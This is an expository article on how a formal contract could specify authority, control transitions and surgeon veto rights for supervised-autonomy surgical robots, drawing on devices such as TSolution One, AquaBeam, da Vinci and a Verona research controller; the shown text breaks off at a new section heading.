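# What a formal supervised-autonomy contract for surgical robots would specify: authority, transitions and veto rights

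## Surgical robots, levels of autonomy and the idea of a contract

A supervised-autonomy contract for a surgical robot is a written specification of who controls the robot at each moment, how control passes between surgeon and machine, and what happens when the surgeon cancels an action. It must be precise enough for an engineer to check the robot's behaviour against it. No standards body has adopted a document under that name, but the parts of such a contract exist separately in hospital devices, laboratory controllers, mathematical proofs and regulatory guidance.

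### Teleoperation, shared control and supervised autonomy

Surgeons control most surgical robots by teleoperation, moving the instruments from a distance. The best-known system is the da Vinci, which the American company Intuitive Surgical introduced in 2000. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) gives totals of almost 7,000 installed units and more than 10 million operations. The surgeon sits at a console in the non-sterile part of the operating room, views a three-dimensional image from a camera inside the patient, and moves two hand controllers. At the operating table, robotic arms hold the camera and the instruments, which are long shafts with jointed tips that enter the body through small incisions. A computer tracks the surgeon's hands and moves the tips to match, usually scaling the movement down and filtering out tremor.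 Pedals activate the electric cutting current or briefly disconnect the hand controllers so that the surgeon can return both hands to a comfortable position. An assistant stays beside the patient to staple, rinse, apply suction and hold tissue out of the way.

The instruments do nothing until the surgeon moves. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, call this transparent teleoperation and credit it with winning surgical robots regulatory approval. It also allowed Intuitive to claim that the surgeon bears the whole responsibility unless the equipment fails. Of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company up to 2016, two reached trial. In a contract, *authority* would mean the right to determine what the robot does at a given moment, and the *holder* would be the person or system that has that right. Under transparent teleoperation, the surgeon has authority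 over every motion.

Other robots share authority with the surgeon. In *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, Yip and Das (2017) use the term shared control for systems in which human and machine act on the same instrument at the same time. One example is the Mako, an arm for preparing bone before a joint replacement. The surgeon moves the cutting tool by hand, and the arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the planned area, a limit engineers call a virtual fixture or a no-go boundary. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the tool at all. They attribute the arrangement mainly to the approval process and to how much of the operation seemed safe to give to a computer.

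Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a surgeon watches and can intervene. ROBODOC, another bone-cutting robot, works this way. The surgeon first implants titanium pins in the patient's leg, and a CT scan records the pins together with the bone. Software uses the scan to plan the cutter's path, and the surgeon verifies the plan. In the operating room, the robot locates the pins to align the plan with the leg, then mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches. Orthopaedics adopted automation early because bone keeps its shape, so a plan based on a scan from a week earlier still fits. Soft tissue shifts and deforms between the scan and the operation, and again during the operation.

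### Six levels of autonomy

The usual scale for these differences comes from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, who adapted the idea from self-driving cars. The examples below follow theirs, except that level 3 uses a bone-milling robot, which is closer to the subject than their powered artificial leg.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Teleoperated instruments that scale down the surgeon's movements |
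| 1, robot assistance | The human has continuous control; the robot guides or supports | A no-go boundary around the cutting area |
| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it | A running suture along a line that the surgeon indicates |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the human selects or approves one | Milling bone to a plan that software drew up from the patient's scan |
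| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A "robotic surgeon" able to perform a general surgeon's whole repertoire |

The most important step for a contract is the one from level 1 to level 2. Up to level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously. From level 2, the surgeon gives discrete commands and the machine determines the motion between them.

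Few robots in clinical use have taken that step. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. Of the three at level 3, one mills bone, one takes samples from the prostate and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. All three had clinical test data, compared with only 13 of the 42 robots at level 1. The safeguard at both level 2 and level 3 is that the surgeon has to review what the robot proposes to do and decide whether it should go ahead.

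No newer count seems to have replaced this one. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) still relied on it in August 2026. The total of 49 is certainly out of date, since MedTech Dive's *5 robotic surgery trends to watch in 2026* reported US approval for a Medtronic robot and a pending application from Johnson & Johnson. Both companies compete with the da Vinci, so their robots probably belong near the bottom of the scale and would not change the proportions much.

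The 86% figure, however, depends on how level 0 is defined. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for devices with no robot in them, which puts a plain teleoperated system at level 1. Yang and colleagues put the same system at level 0, so *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026) can describe most commercial robots as having no autonomy without disputing what the robots do. Ratings for bone milling vary more widely. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2024) lists ROBODOC at level 0 for its first hip operations in 1992 and at level 2 for knee replacements in 2000. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, a later robot from the company that sells ROBODOC, at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts supervised autonomous milling at level 4.

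### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

A finer description than the six-level scale of Yang and colleagues appeared in the same year. The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017) divides the work of a medical system into four functions: *monitoring* the situation, *generating* options for action, *selecting* one and *executing* it. If each function belongs to either a human or a computer, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the work, too many for six levels to distinguish. If the two can also share a function, there are 3⁴ = 81.

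Two surgical robots can have different levels of autonomy even when the surgeon has the same authority over their motion. With TSolution One, which mills bone for knee implants, software generates a plan to suit the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon selects the final plan by revising and approving it. The robot then executes the plan and tracks its own progress while the surgeon monitors a screen and the cutter. Lee and colleagues rate the robot at level 3 because software generates the plan, but that step is over before the cutter touches bone. The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, is at level 2 because the surgeon defines the treatment map. Once either robot starts removing tissue, the surgeon watches it cut by itself.

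Robots at the same level can also divide authority differently. Level 1, as Lee and colleagues define it, includes both plain teleoperated robots and robots that constrain the surgeon's hand, so the level alone doesn't show whether the machine can stop the surgeon's hand. A Mako-style boundary gives the surgeon authority over the direction of the cut and the software authority over its limit, whereas plain teleoperation gives the surgeon authority over both.

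Monitoring is the least settled of the four functions. Yang and colleagues describe a surgical robot at level 3 as able to work without close oversight, yet the surgeon who uses TSolution One is supposed to watch throughout, and Lee and colleagues add that a surgeon may supervise at any level. The level therefore does not determine whether anyone is watching. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the software may recommend, how far the work may proceed without human input, and who approves it, overrides it and is accountable for it. A contract needs at least that much detail, both for the device as a whole and for each moment of the task.

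### What engineers mean by a contract

Engineers borrowed the word "contract" from law and gave it a narrower meaning. Its use in software goes back to the 1980s, when Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, proposed that every routine should specify the conditions its caller must meet and the results it guarantees in return. For a robot, the conditions become a set of assumptions about its surroundings (A), and the promised results become a set of guarantees about its behaviour (G). The robot satisfies the contract (A, G) if G permits everything the robot can do in any surroundings where A holds.

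Suppose a milling robot's contract assumes that the bone stays within one millimetre of its recorded position, and guarantees that the cutter never leaves the volume the surgeon approved. If the leg slips by five millimetres, the robot may cut outside that volume without breaking the contract, because the guarantee applies only while the assumption holds. An engineer therefore adds a fallback that assumes only that the position sensor and the brake work, and guarantees that the cutter stops within a fixed time after the bone has moved too far. In soft tissue, where the original assumptions fail very often, fallbacks may well make up most of the contract.

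The contract discussed here is an engineering contract, which constrains the behaviour of a component. Nobody signs it or can sue under it, as they could with a legal agreement, and a breach shows up as a failed test or a flaw in a proof. It does not allocate liability, but it could still matter in court, because a log of who held authority at each moment is evidence on the point that Intuitive's claim about responsibility depends on.

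To write down who has control and when, engineers usually divide a machine's operation into *states*. Four will do for the milling robot:

- *manual*: the surgeon moves the arm;
- *ready*: the robot has an approved plan and waits;
- *cutting*: the robot moves the arm and the cutter turns;
- *paused*: the cutter has stopped and the arm holds still.

A *transition* is a change of holder or of level of autonomy. It is also a *handover* when control passes from one holder to another. A *guard* is a condition that must be true before a transition may happen. To go from *ready* to *cutting*, the robot might need an approved plan, a position error below one millimetre and the surgeon's foot on a pedal, all at the same time. Any one failure should be enough to move it from *cutting* to *paused*, whether the foot comes off the pedal, the bone moves or the sensor loses its view.

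An *invariant* is a statement that stays true whatever happens, such as "the cutter turns only in the state *cutting*" or "each part of the motion has exactly one holder". To prove it, an engineer shows that it holds at the start and that no transition can make it false. It then holds after any sequence of transitions, so nobody has to test them all. The proof covers the model of the robot and still assumes that the sensor reports the bone's true position.

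The *paused* state is meant to be a *safe state*, one in which the robot can wait without harming the patient. The robot can remain powered on in this state, because an arm holding a blood vessel aside may do more damage by going limp than by staying where it is.

*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for autonomous robots in general, contains a rule built from such parts. A robot's permission to work at a given autonomy level carries conditions, and when the permission fails them it passes to the state "suspended" and drops one level, without waiting for a human decision. As a guard this is clear and checkable. In an operating room it is incomplete, because a lower level gives work back to a surgeon, possibly in the middle of a cut, and the rule would also have to name the safe state in which the robot waits until the surgeon has taken over. (The proposal avoids the difficulty by capping clinical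 actions on the body at assisted execution. TSolution One's milling would exceed that cap.)

### What an automated function should declare

The IEC document is the nearest thing to an official basis for a contract, but it is guidance for manufacturers and lacks the force of a standard. It covers the operator's situational awareness, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction, all of which affect whether a surgeon can intervene in practice. But its drafters thought higher levels of autonomy were too new and changing too quickly for general standardization. Researchers have not filled this gap. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of surgical robots that learn their skills, and found formal verification, explicit safety constraints or evaluation in line with regulation in fewer than 3% of the applied work.

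*The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, October 2026), a review written largely by surgeons, lists what such a document could contain. It examines how one surgeon at a console coordinates camera, instruments and energy, and when that concentration of control becomes dangerous. Marano and colleagues argue that autonomy "must be described by function and level", and that each automated function should come with a declaration of seven things. They name the seven without defining them. The second and third columns of the table are one way of reading them as parts of a contract.

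| Declaration | Counterpart in a contract | For a bone-milling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Assumptions about patient and task | Knee replacement; bone only |
| Required conditions | Guards | Approved plan; position error below the limit |
| Uncertainty | A quantity that a guard can test | Estimated error in the bone's position |
| Handover plan | Transitions between holders | The cutter stops and withdraws before the surgeon takes the arm |
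| Failure modes | Events that break an assumption, each with a safe state | The leg slips; the sensor loses the bone |
| Override rights | Veto | Who may stop the cutter, and by what means |
| Accountable supervisor | None that software can check | A named surgeon |

The *veto* in the sixth row is a surgeon's command that cancels the robot's current or proposed action and that the robot may not refuse.

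Marano and colleagues state that their framework is unvalidated, with no appraisal by a panel of users and no prospective study. From an engineering standpoint, their list is also incomplete because it contains conditions and rights but no guarantee or time limit. A robot could have a declared override right and still take three seconds to obey. The review goes further than the engineering scheme in describing who holds authority. Marano and colleagues warn that in a sudden heavy bleed, the console surgeon may hold on to functions that should pass immediately to the bedside team. A contract that names only "surgeon" and "robot" would have no transition for that handover.

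Any supervised robot therefore raises three questions: who holds authority over each function, how authority moves from one holder to another, and what a veto does. Even the milling robot could respond to the surgeon's veto in several ways. It could freeze with the cutter still in the bone, withdraw along the path it came by, or discard the approved plan, so that the surgeon has to approve a new one before cutting resumes.

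## Robots already in hospitals: permission by pedal, sensor and console

Surgical robots in clinical use already have rules about who may move what, and when. Manufacturers build these rules into buttons, sensors and software, and surgeons learn them in training. The table compares the bone-milling TSolution One (and its predecessor, ROBODOC), the AquaBeam water jet and the teleoperated da Vinci.

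| Robot | Who starts the motion | Who or what stops it | What comes before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC and TSolution One | The surgeon, once, after approving a plan and matching it to the bone | The surgeon, with a button; software, if the bone moves or the cutting force is too high | Dealing with the cause; if the bone has moved, matching the plan to it again |
| AquaBeam | The surgeon, with a pedal, after marking the treatment area on ultrasound | The surgeon | For each further pass, a new decision by the surgeon |
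| da Vinci | The surgeon at the console, by moving the hand controllers | The surgeon, by leaning back from the viewer or pressing the clutch; anyone who reaches an emergency stop | The surgeon's head in the viewer and the hand controllers matched to the instruments |

### Bone milling: one approval, then cutting until someone stops it

A knee replacement with TSolution One begins at a planning workstation, where the surgeon spends 15 to 20 minutes fitting a virtual implant to a model of the patient's bones. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps in the operating room. The team fixes the leg in a holder, drives pins into the thighbone and shinbone, and connects the pins to a frame on the robot so that the bones cannot shift relative to the arm. The surgeon touches a probe to a series of points on each bone, and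 software positions the model so that its surface fits those points. This step, called *registration*, turns the approved plan into positions in the robot's workspace. The surgeon then activates the robot, which makes all the planned cuts.

After that, the robot needs no further permission. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*, a 2025 review, describes ROBODOC as working without direct manual input, with an emergency stop button for anything unexpected. The cutting therefore continues unless the surgeon stops it. On TSolution One, the button is on a handheld control and latches mechanically, according to Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), a consultancy's copy of the FDA clearance summary. Once pressed, the button stays down until somebody releases it, so the stop remains in force after the surgeon lets go.

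The thinking behind these controls goes back to the first ROBODOC. Jung (2016), in *ROBODOC® System*, an excerpt from a doctoral thesis on robot safety, lists four requirements that a surgeon who used the robot gave its engineers: it should never run away, never press too hard and never cut outside a set volume, and the surgeon must be in charge at all times. The engineers took "in charge" to mean that the surgeon receives timely information and can stop the motion at any moment. These rights to information and veto fall far short of authority over the motion. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008), the manufacturer's submission to the FDA, is vaguer. It says ROBODOC carries out the plan "under direct control by the surgeon", which could equally describe a teleoperated robot.

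ROBODOC's software can also interrupt the cut when a force sensor detects too much load on the cutter. At 1.5 kilograms-force (about 15 newtons), the robot pauses, which halts the arm and turns off the cutter. At 3 kilograms-force, the safety system removes power from both. Industrial standards make a similar distinction between categories of stop. Either reaction interrupts the normal sequence and starts a recovery routine, so the robot does not simply resume cutting when the force drops. A contract would define the pause and the loss of power as separate states, each with its own exit conditions.

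Two other features in Jung's list matter for a veto. The software limits the arm's speed and torque so that staff have time to stop it before it does harm, so the stop button's usefulness depends on limits set elsewhere in the program. During cutting, the software checks that the cutter's tip stays within a safety volume, with a margin of 3 mm. It derives that volume from the shape of the implant and keeps it separate from the file of cutting paths, so a corrupted path file could misdirect the cutter but would not also corrupt the check.

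The assumption most likely to fail is that the bone stays where it was at registration. A bone-motion monitor detects movement, and the simplest response is to stop, register again and restart. *Bone motion tracking system*, an expired patent listed on Google Patents, proposes a graded response. A passive jointed arm attached to the bone measures its position 10 to 100 times a second. Movement below about half a millimetre or half a degree has no effect. Above that threshold, the software updates the registration and the robot continues cutting. Above a second threshold, for example 10 mm or 10 degrees, the robot pauses. Devices in hospitals may use other values or not use this scheme at all. TSolution One has two recovery markers that the team can use to restore the registration after the bone has moved.

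Such interruptions are common enough to show up in clinical results. Dungy and Netravali summarize a series of 97 hip operations performed with ROBODOC between 1997 and 2002, nine of which had technical complications. In five of the nine, the monitor paused the cut, the team registered the bone again and the operation took slightly longer. The other four were two cracks in the shaft of the thighbone, damage to the rim of the hip socket, and a defect milled into the bony prominence at the top of the thighbone. Dungy and Netravali, a paid consultant and an employee of TSolution One's manufacturer, stress that the safety system was working as designed when it paused the cuts. They have a point, because successful stops make up more than half of the 9.3% technical complication rate that *Evidence for robots* gives for the series. A log kept under a contract should separately count guards that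 worked and injuries that no guard prevented.

Soft tissue has no automatic protection. Liow and colleagues point out that TSolution One cannot tell one kind of tissue from another, so the surgeon has to hold ligaments and muscle out of the cutter's way or stop it. In *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* (2026), the surgeon can revise the plan during the operation but still supervises the milling to protect soft tissue. In assume-guarantee terms, the robot guarantees the shape of the cut on the assumption that only bone is in its path, which only the surgeon can ensure.

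Abandoning a robotic procedure carries its own risk. Liow and colleagues did so in 10% of their patients, finishing by hand, and cite a rate of 22% from elsewhere. They also report that 3.2% of patients needed early revision surgery because of technical errors that followed an abandoned procedure. In one case, the shinbone part of the implant ended up too far to the side. The percentages fit a group of about 31 patients, so this one case may account for the whole 3.2%. Still, the injury came after the robot had stopped safely, so besides governing the stop, a contract would need to record which cuts are finished and whether the surgeon has the tools to complete the rest by hand.

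Newer knee robots may make some of this obsolete. *Real-time intraoperative motion-following robotic assistance improves efficiency and accuracy* (2026) compares the usual rigid leg holder with a system that follows the limb as it moves. The contract for such a robot would depend on an uninterrupted view of the markers on the bone rather than on the bone staying still. An instrument or a hand can block that view at any time.

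### The AquaBeam: a plan minutes old and a pedal

Prostate tissue deforms too easily for a plan based on an earlier scan, so surgeons using AquaBeam plan the cut in the operating room. Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017), a copy of the FDA's decision on the first version, describes the steps. The team clamps two arms to the bed rails, one for the handpiece that carries the water jet and one for an ultrasound probe. The surgeon marks landmarks on the live ultrasound image, selects the angles through which the jet will sweep, and sets the width and depth of the cut. *Integrated management strategies for benign prostatic hyperplasia* adds that the planned cut should avoid the neck of the bladder, the external sphincter and the ducts that carry semen. Once the console accepts the plan, the surgeon presses a foot pedal to begin.

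The robot now has authority over the jet's path, but the surgeon keeps some authority over its strength, because buttons on the motor unit raise or lower the pump's power during treatment. A surgeon who sees the jet cutting too deeply can weaken it without cancelling the plan, whereas a surgeon using the TSolution One milling robot mainly chooses between continuing and stopping.

Later versions have kept the pedal. FDA (2026) records a new clearance on 23 June 2026, and Innolitics (2026) lists the foot pedal among that model's components. But the 2017 decision describes only the effect of pressing it. If releasing the pedal stops the jet, the surgeon renews permission throughout the treatment by holding it down; otherwise, the pedal is only a start button and the surgeon needs another way to stop. The FDA requires physicians' training to cover how to override or stop the resection. A contract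 would define the effects of both pressing and releasing the pedal, and set a time limit for the jet to shut off.

Restarting the jet for a second pass requires a new decision by the surgeon. In *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia*, a three-year follow-up of Italian patients, every patient had at least one planned pass, and the surgeon chose whether to do a second after judging how much tissue remained and whether the cavity was adequate. An interruption in the middle of a pass is harder to handle because the contour is tied to the positions of the handpiece and the prostate. If either has shifted, a careful rule would make the surgeon check the alignment on ultrasound before the jet resumes. The robot's task ends in a planned handover to the surgeon, who removes loose tissue and stops the bleeding with other instruments.

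Software can now help draw the contour. Innolitics describes an optional feature, FirstAssist AI, that proposes the nozzle position, the prostate boundary and a set of landmarks for the surgeon to adjust. The pedal and the jet stay the same, but software now generates part of the plan and the surgeon selects. That same difference separated TSolution One from the AquaBeam on the scale of Lee and colleagues. A contract for this version would have to require a real review of the landmarks before the pedal becomes active.

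### The da Vinci: which surgeon?

Of the four robots that Integrated Surgical Systems compared for the FDA, only the da Vinci had no pre-surgical plan for anyone to approve, because the surgeon's movements generate its instructions in real time. Permission therefore depends on a person being present, and the console checks for that person throughout the operation.

A sensor at the viewer detects the surgeon's head. When the surgeon leans back, the instruments stop following the hand controllers and stay in place, keeping their grip on any tissue or needle. To resume, the surgeon looks into the viewer again. Before control returns, the console turns the controllers to match the orientation of the instrument tips, and the surgeon closes finger and thumb to match the grip of the jaws. Without this last step, a surgeon who returned with open fingers could drop a needle or let go of a vessel when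 control resumed.

The instruments also stay still while the surgeon presses the clutch, the pedal that disconnects the hand controllers, and nobody else gains control during that time. A contract therefore needs separate entries for who has control of an instrument and whether it may currently move. An assistant at the operating table can also press a button on an arm to reposition it by hand or change its instrument. The console does not drive that arm meanwhile, so control passes to the assistant, even though the surgeon at the console may have done nothing.

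When a robot has two consoles, "the surgeon" could mean either of two people. Intuitive introduced this arrangement in 2009, mainly for teaching. Both surgeons see the same image, and a touchscreen assigns each instrument to one console. A trainee may hold two instruments while the teacher holds the third, and they can exchange them during the operation. The surgeon who receives an instrument first has to match the controller to it, as after an absence, because the instrument may be holding something. Each part of the motion must still have exactly one holder, as in the milling example, but the software has to maintain this invariant for each instrument separately, and the holder has to be a named person.

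Either the trainee or the teacher can start the exchange of an instrument. If the trainee must release it first, neither is surprised, but a frightened trainee could delay a rescue. Letting the teacher take it at will makes the rescue faster, but the trainee may lose control halfway through a movement. A contract could allow both, so that the trainee normally releases the instrument but the teacher can take it in an emergency, with the instrument freezing before control passes.

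Autonomous tasks make the gap more serious. Suppose a trainee tells a future robot to tie a knot by itself and leans back from the viewer while the teacher keeps watching. A rule that lets the robot continue "while the surgeon is present" is ambiguous here, because one surgeon is present and the other is not. If the person who approved the task must also supervise it, the robot should stop. If supervision can pass to the teacher, that is a transition, and the teacher should have to accept it. The same ambiguity exists in bone milling, where Liow and colleagues report that an employee of the manufacturer has to be on site "to control the robot" and correct workspace errors. Presumably the employee operates the equipment on the surgeon's behalf, but "the operator" in a rule could refer to either of them.

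### Remote surgery and a broken connection

Two surgeons in different places might both claim control of the same robot. *From the operating room to the cloud* (Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti, 2026) describes a study on pigs in which surgeons in Orlando and Shanghai, about 13,000 km apart, took turns controlling one robot over two days. They transferred control of the instruments several times in each operation, including during critical steps, with a median round-trip delay of 139 milliseconds. The study shows that the transfer can work technically, but it did not test outcomes in human patients or what two surgeons do when they disagree.

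Surgeons have since operated over longer delays. In May 2026 a surgeon in Guyana freed an artery in the chest wall of a patient in Indore, India, almost 20,000 km away, with a delay of 290 to 300 milliseconds. Yadav and colleagues caution that this and several other landmark cases are known from trade press or company announcements. They also propose a readiness framework that sets a limit of 150 to 155 milliseconds when the remote surgeon performs the whole operation. A guard with that limit would have blocked the Indore operation, which reportedly took four hours and fifty minutes and had no adverse events. Elsewhere the same review treats 200 to 300 milliseconds as the critical range for direct control, so the right limit for the guard is unsettled and probably depends on the task. If 300 milliseconds is the round-trip delay, an instrument moving at 10 mm a second travels 3 mm between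 an event in the patient and the arrival of the remote surgeon's command to stop, plus the distance it covers while the surgeon reacts.

Yadav and colleagues propose that a surgeon be scrubbed and ready at the bedside whenever a remote colleague takes temporary control. For a fully remote operation, they add automatic monitoring of the connection and a protocol for aborting. A contract also has to specify when control passes to the bedside surgeon. The profession has not agreed on this. The Society for Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Boundaries and Emerging Frameworks in Robotic, Incisionless, and Distributed Surgery* (2026) listed connectivity and "fail-safe transition" among the questions to discuss at a meeting in July 2026.

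When the line fails, neither surgeon can be sure what the other believes. The remote surgeon may keep sending commands, while the bedside surgeon assumes that the robot is free. The record of who has control should therefore sit in the computer beside the patient, which can apply a fixed sequence:

1. The remote surgeon's authority lasts only while fresh signals arrive from the distant console.
2. If none arrives within a set time, the instruments hold their position and the bedside surgeon becomes the holder.
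3. The computer discards any delayed commands that arrive afterwards.
4. When the connection returns, the remote surgeon regains control only after the bedside surgeon hands it back.

The last rule prevents the instruments from moving while someone is leaning over the patient to remove them. The second rule is the weakest, because holding still is safe only briefly. A bleeding vessel may need attention within seconds, and a bedside surgeon who is scrubbed but has no console will have to use hand-held instruments or open the patient.

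While the connection works, both surgeons can have the right to stop the robot, but only one can have the right to move it. If both steered the same instrument, it would move in ways neither intended, whereas two stop commands do not conflict. A mistaken stop delays the operation and occasionally does more harm if it interrupts the control of bleeding. In most tasks, giving a veto to the person who can see the patient directly is worth that risk.

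### Hold-to-run control as continuous consent

A *hold-to-run control* is a pedal or button that permits motion only while someone presses it. Its advantage is that stopping requires no new action. A surgeon using TSolution One has to notice a problem, decide to stop and press a button, whereas lifting a foot is enough with a hold-to-run pedal. The robot also stops if the surgeon stumbles or walks away. A broken cable or a lost connection to a distant console stops it too, provided that the robot treats a missing signal as a released pedal.

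A pedal can also stop a robot's movement instead of permitting it, and the two kinds of pedal could look identical. *Preliminary clinical experience of robot-assisted surgery in treatment with genioplasty* describes a robot that drills the chin bone before reshaping, with a foot switch that cuts off the instrument's movement. If the wire to such a switch breaks, the robot may keep moving when the surgeon presses it.

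Hold-to-run control works well as a form of consent because the surgeon can withdraw it at any moment without giving a reason. However, the pedal measures only pressure. A surgeon can keep a foot down while looking at a monitor, talking to the anaesthetist or thinking about the next step, and during a long task holding the pedal becomes part of the surgeon's posture. Someone who collapses onto the pedal may even hold it down. Frightened operators of industrial robots sometimes clench a hand instead of opening it, so many handheld controls for these robots have a three-position switch that stops the robot when it is either released or squeezed hard. An ordinary foot pedal has no third position, so pressing it harder does not stop the robot.

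The da Vinci's head sensor is somewhat better evidence of watching, because a surgeon whose head is in the viewer has the operation in front of both eyes, but it detects only where the head is. A surgeon can also be looking in the wrong place for the task. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* advises surgeons to watch the surgical field as well as the screen, since the Mako's screen shows bone but not the soft tissue around it. A surgeon could satisfy a gaze sensor by looking steadily at the screen and still miss the soft tissue that needed protection. Only experiments can show whether people who are watching notice an error in time.

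A released pedal is also ambiguous. The surgeon may have briefly shifted weight or may have seen the robot heading for an artery. If pressing again always resumes the motion, a surgeon who lifted their foot in alarm and put it back by reflex would restart the dangerous movement. If every release cancels the plan, a brief slip forces the team to repeat its approvals, and some surgeons will learn to press harder to avoid slips. A contract can separate the two meanings by treating a release as a pause and giving the veto its own command, such as a latched button. A second press would resume the same movement only if the pause was short and the guards still held. A veto would cancel the action until the surgeon approved a new one.

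Each press of the pedal should also approve only one step. Surgeons using the AquaBeam decide whether to make a second pass after seeing the result of the first. Similarly, before a robot cuts a vessel it has clipped, the surgeon should have to lift their foot, inspect the clips and press again.

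## Two research controllers that switch control during a task: Verona and DLR

Autonomous robots in hospitals rarely hand over control. A bone mill or a water jet carries out its plan, and the surgeon does the rest with other tools. A robot that helped throughout an operation would take and return control many times, and its software would need a rule for each exchange. Two European research groups have written such rules. Engineers at the University of Verona built a robotic assistant that moves step by step through an explicit set of states, and those at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a teleoperated system that lets the surgeon change the level of autonomy in the middle of a movement.

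### Verona: a robotic assistant as a state machine

The Verona controller is part of SARAS, an EU-funded project to automate the bedside assistant. Its test case is removing a cancerous prostate. The main surgeon teleoperates two da Vinci instruments and the camera, while two extra robotic arms do the assistant's work. The left arm takes the urinary catheter from the surgeon and pulls it out of the way. The right arm pushes the bladder down and later cuts the suture thread.

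*A supervisory controller for semi-autonomous surgical interventions* (Falezza, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, which splits the software into three parts. *Observers* are functions that turn the robot's position or the camera image into a logical statement, such as "the grasper is closed" or "the catheter has been recognised". The *supervisor* contains the surgical procedure and uses these statements as triggers for transitions, selecting the next movement when a statement arrives. The *dispatcher* passes that movement to lower-level software, which steers the arm around obstacles.

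A year later, Falezza, Piccinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling of Surgical Procedures Using Statecharts for Semi-Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, rewrote the procedure as a statechart. This is a diagram in which boxes are states, arrows are transitions, and a box can contain a smaller state machine of its own. The general notation permits far more than surgery needs, so they restricted it with four rules:

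1. The procedure has exactly three levels: phases (such as dividing the neck of the bladder), actions (grasping the catheter) and *surgemes*, the smallest units of motion (closing the grasper).
2. A surgeme contains no information about the action or phase around it. The same "close" can therefore serve anywhere, but no arrow may lead from a surgeme up to a higher level.
3. Only observers generate triggers. The procedure reacts to them and produces none itself.
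4. No arrow connects two machines that run in parallel.

Four types of surgeme were enough to cover everything both arms do: holding still, moving, rotating the tool, and opening or closing it. In each control cycle, the software starts at the top level and searches for a transition out of the current state that matches a trigger. It takes the first match and stops searching. The state machines nested inside then return to their initial states.

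This structure makes it easy to guarantee that control of an arm has only one holder at a time. Exactly one state is active at each level of the procedure, and only the active surgeme commands the arm. Each arm has its own copy of the chart, and both copies receive the same triggers.

The table condenses the left arm's part of the original chart. The chart does not show who has the catheter, so the second column is based on whose instrument grips it.

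| State of the left arm | Holder of the catheter | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, in a safe position | Nobody | Surgeon says "left arm grasp the catheter" | Search |
| Search, with the arm still | Nobody | Camera software finds the catheter | Follow |
| Follow, 3.5 cm away | Surgeon | Catheter moves fast, then almost stops, within a set time | Approach |
| Approach, rotate, open the grasper | Surgeon | Each movement is complete | Reach |
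| Reach for the catheter | Surgeon | Grasping point reached, or surgeon says "left arm close the instrument" | Close |
| Close the grasper and draw back slightly | Surgeon and robot | Both movements are complete | Wait |
| Wait | Surgeon and robot | Force above the threshold | Pull |
| Wait | Surgeon and robot | Surgeon says "left arm retry" | Approach |
| Pull | Robot | Position reached, or surgeon says "left arm stop" | Hold |
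| Hold | Robot | Surgeon says "left arm pull more" | Pull |

The software has authority over the left arm in every row, and the surgeon influences it only by voice or by moving the catheter. The catheter passes from the surgeon to the robot, and for a moment both hold it. In the *wait* state, the robot keeps still until the surgeon gives a slight tug. If the force sensor detects the tug, the robot has a firm enough hold on the catheter and starts to pull. But the surgeon must still be gripping the catheter to tug it, and the guard does not require them to let go before the robot pulls. A contract could easily add that condition, since the da Vinci's sensors measure whether its jaws are open. It would also have to define who holds the objects the robots handle, as well as who controls the arms.

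A veto has to work in every state, but the voice command "stop" may not. When a surgeon says it while the right arm is pushing the bladder down, the arm holds still and keeps the bladder in place, which is a sensible safe state. For the left arm, however, Falezza and colleagues describe "stop" only for movements in the pulling action. The commands they mention for the approach and the grasp are "retry" and "close the instrument".

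Statecharts can do this neatly, because an arrow that leaves an outer box applies to every state inside it. But the Verona controller searches for triggers from the top down, so an outer "stop" would always take precedence over an inner one, and the arm could no longer respond with the safe state that suits its current movement. Falezza and colleagues call this effect shadowing and advise using different kinds of trigger at different levels. In this controller, an outer transition also resets the inner machines. After a stop, the chart would no longer record that the grasper was holding a catheter, so the software would have to store that fact elsewhere.

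A small inconsistency in the paper also shows why engineers should let a computer check such charts. The list of symbols reserves the right arm's trigger 22 for "stop", but the description of the procedure uses the same number for "retry" and "close the instrument". Read literally, this means that a surgeon who calls "stop" while the scissors are approaching the thread will make them cut. This is probably a typo that never reached the software, but a program that checked the chart against the rule "after a veto, no tool closes" would find it at once.

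### From surgeons' knowledge to a chart

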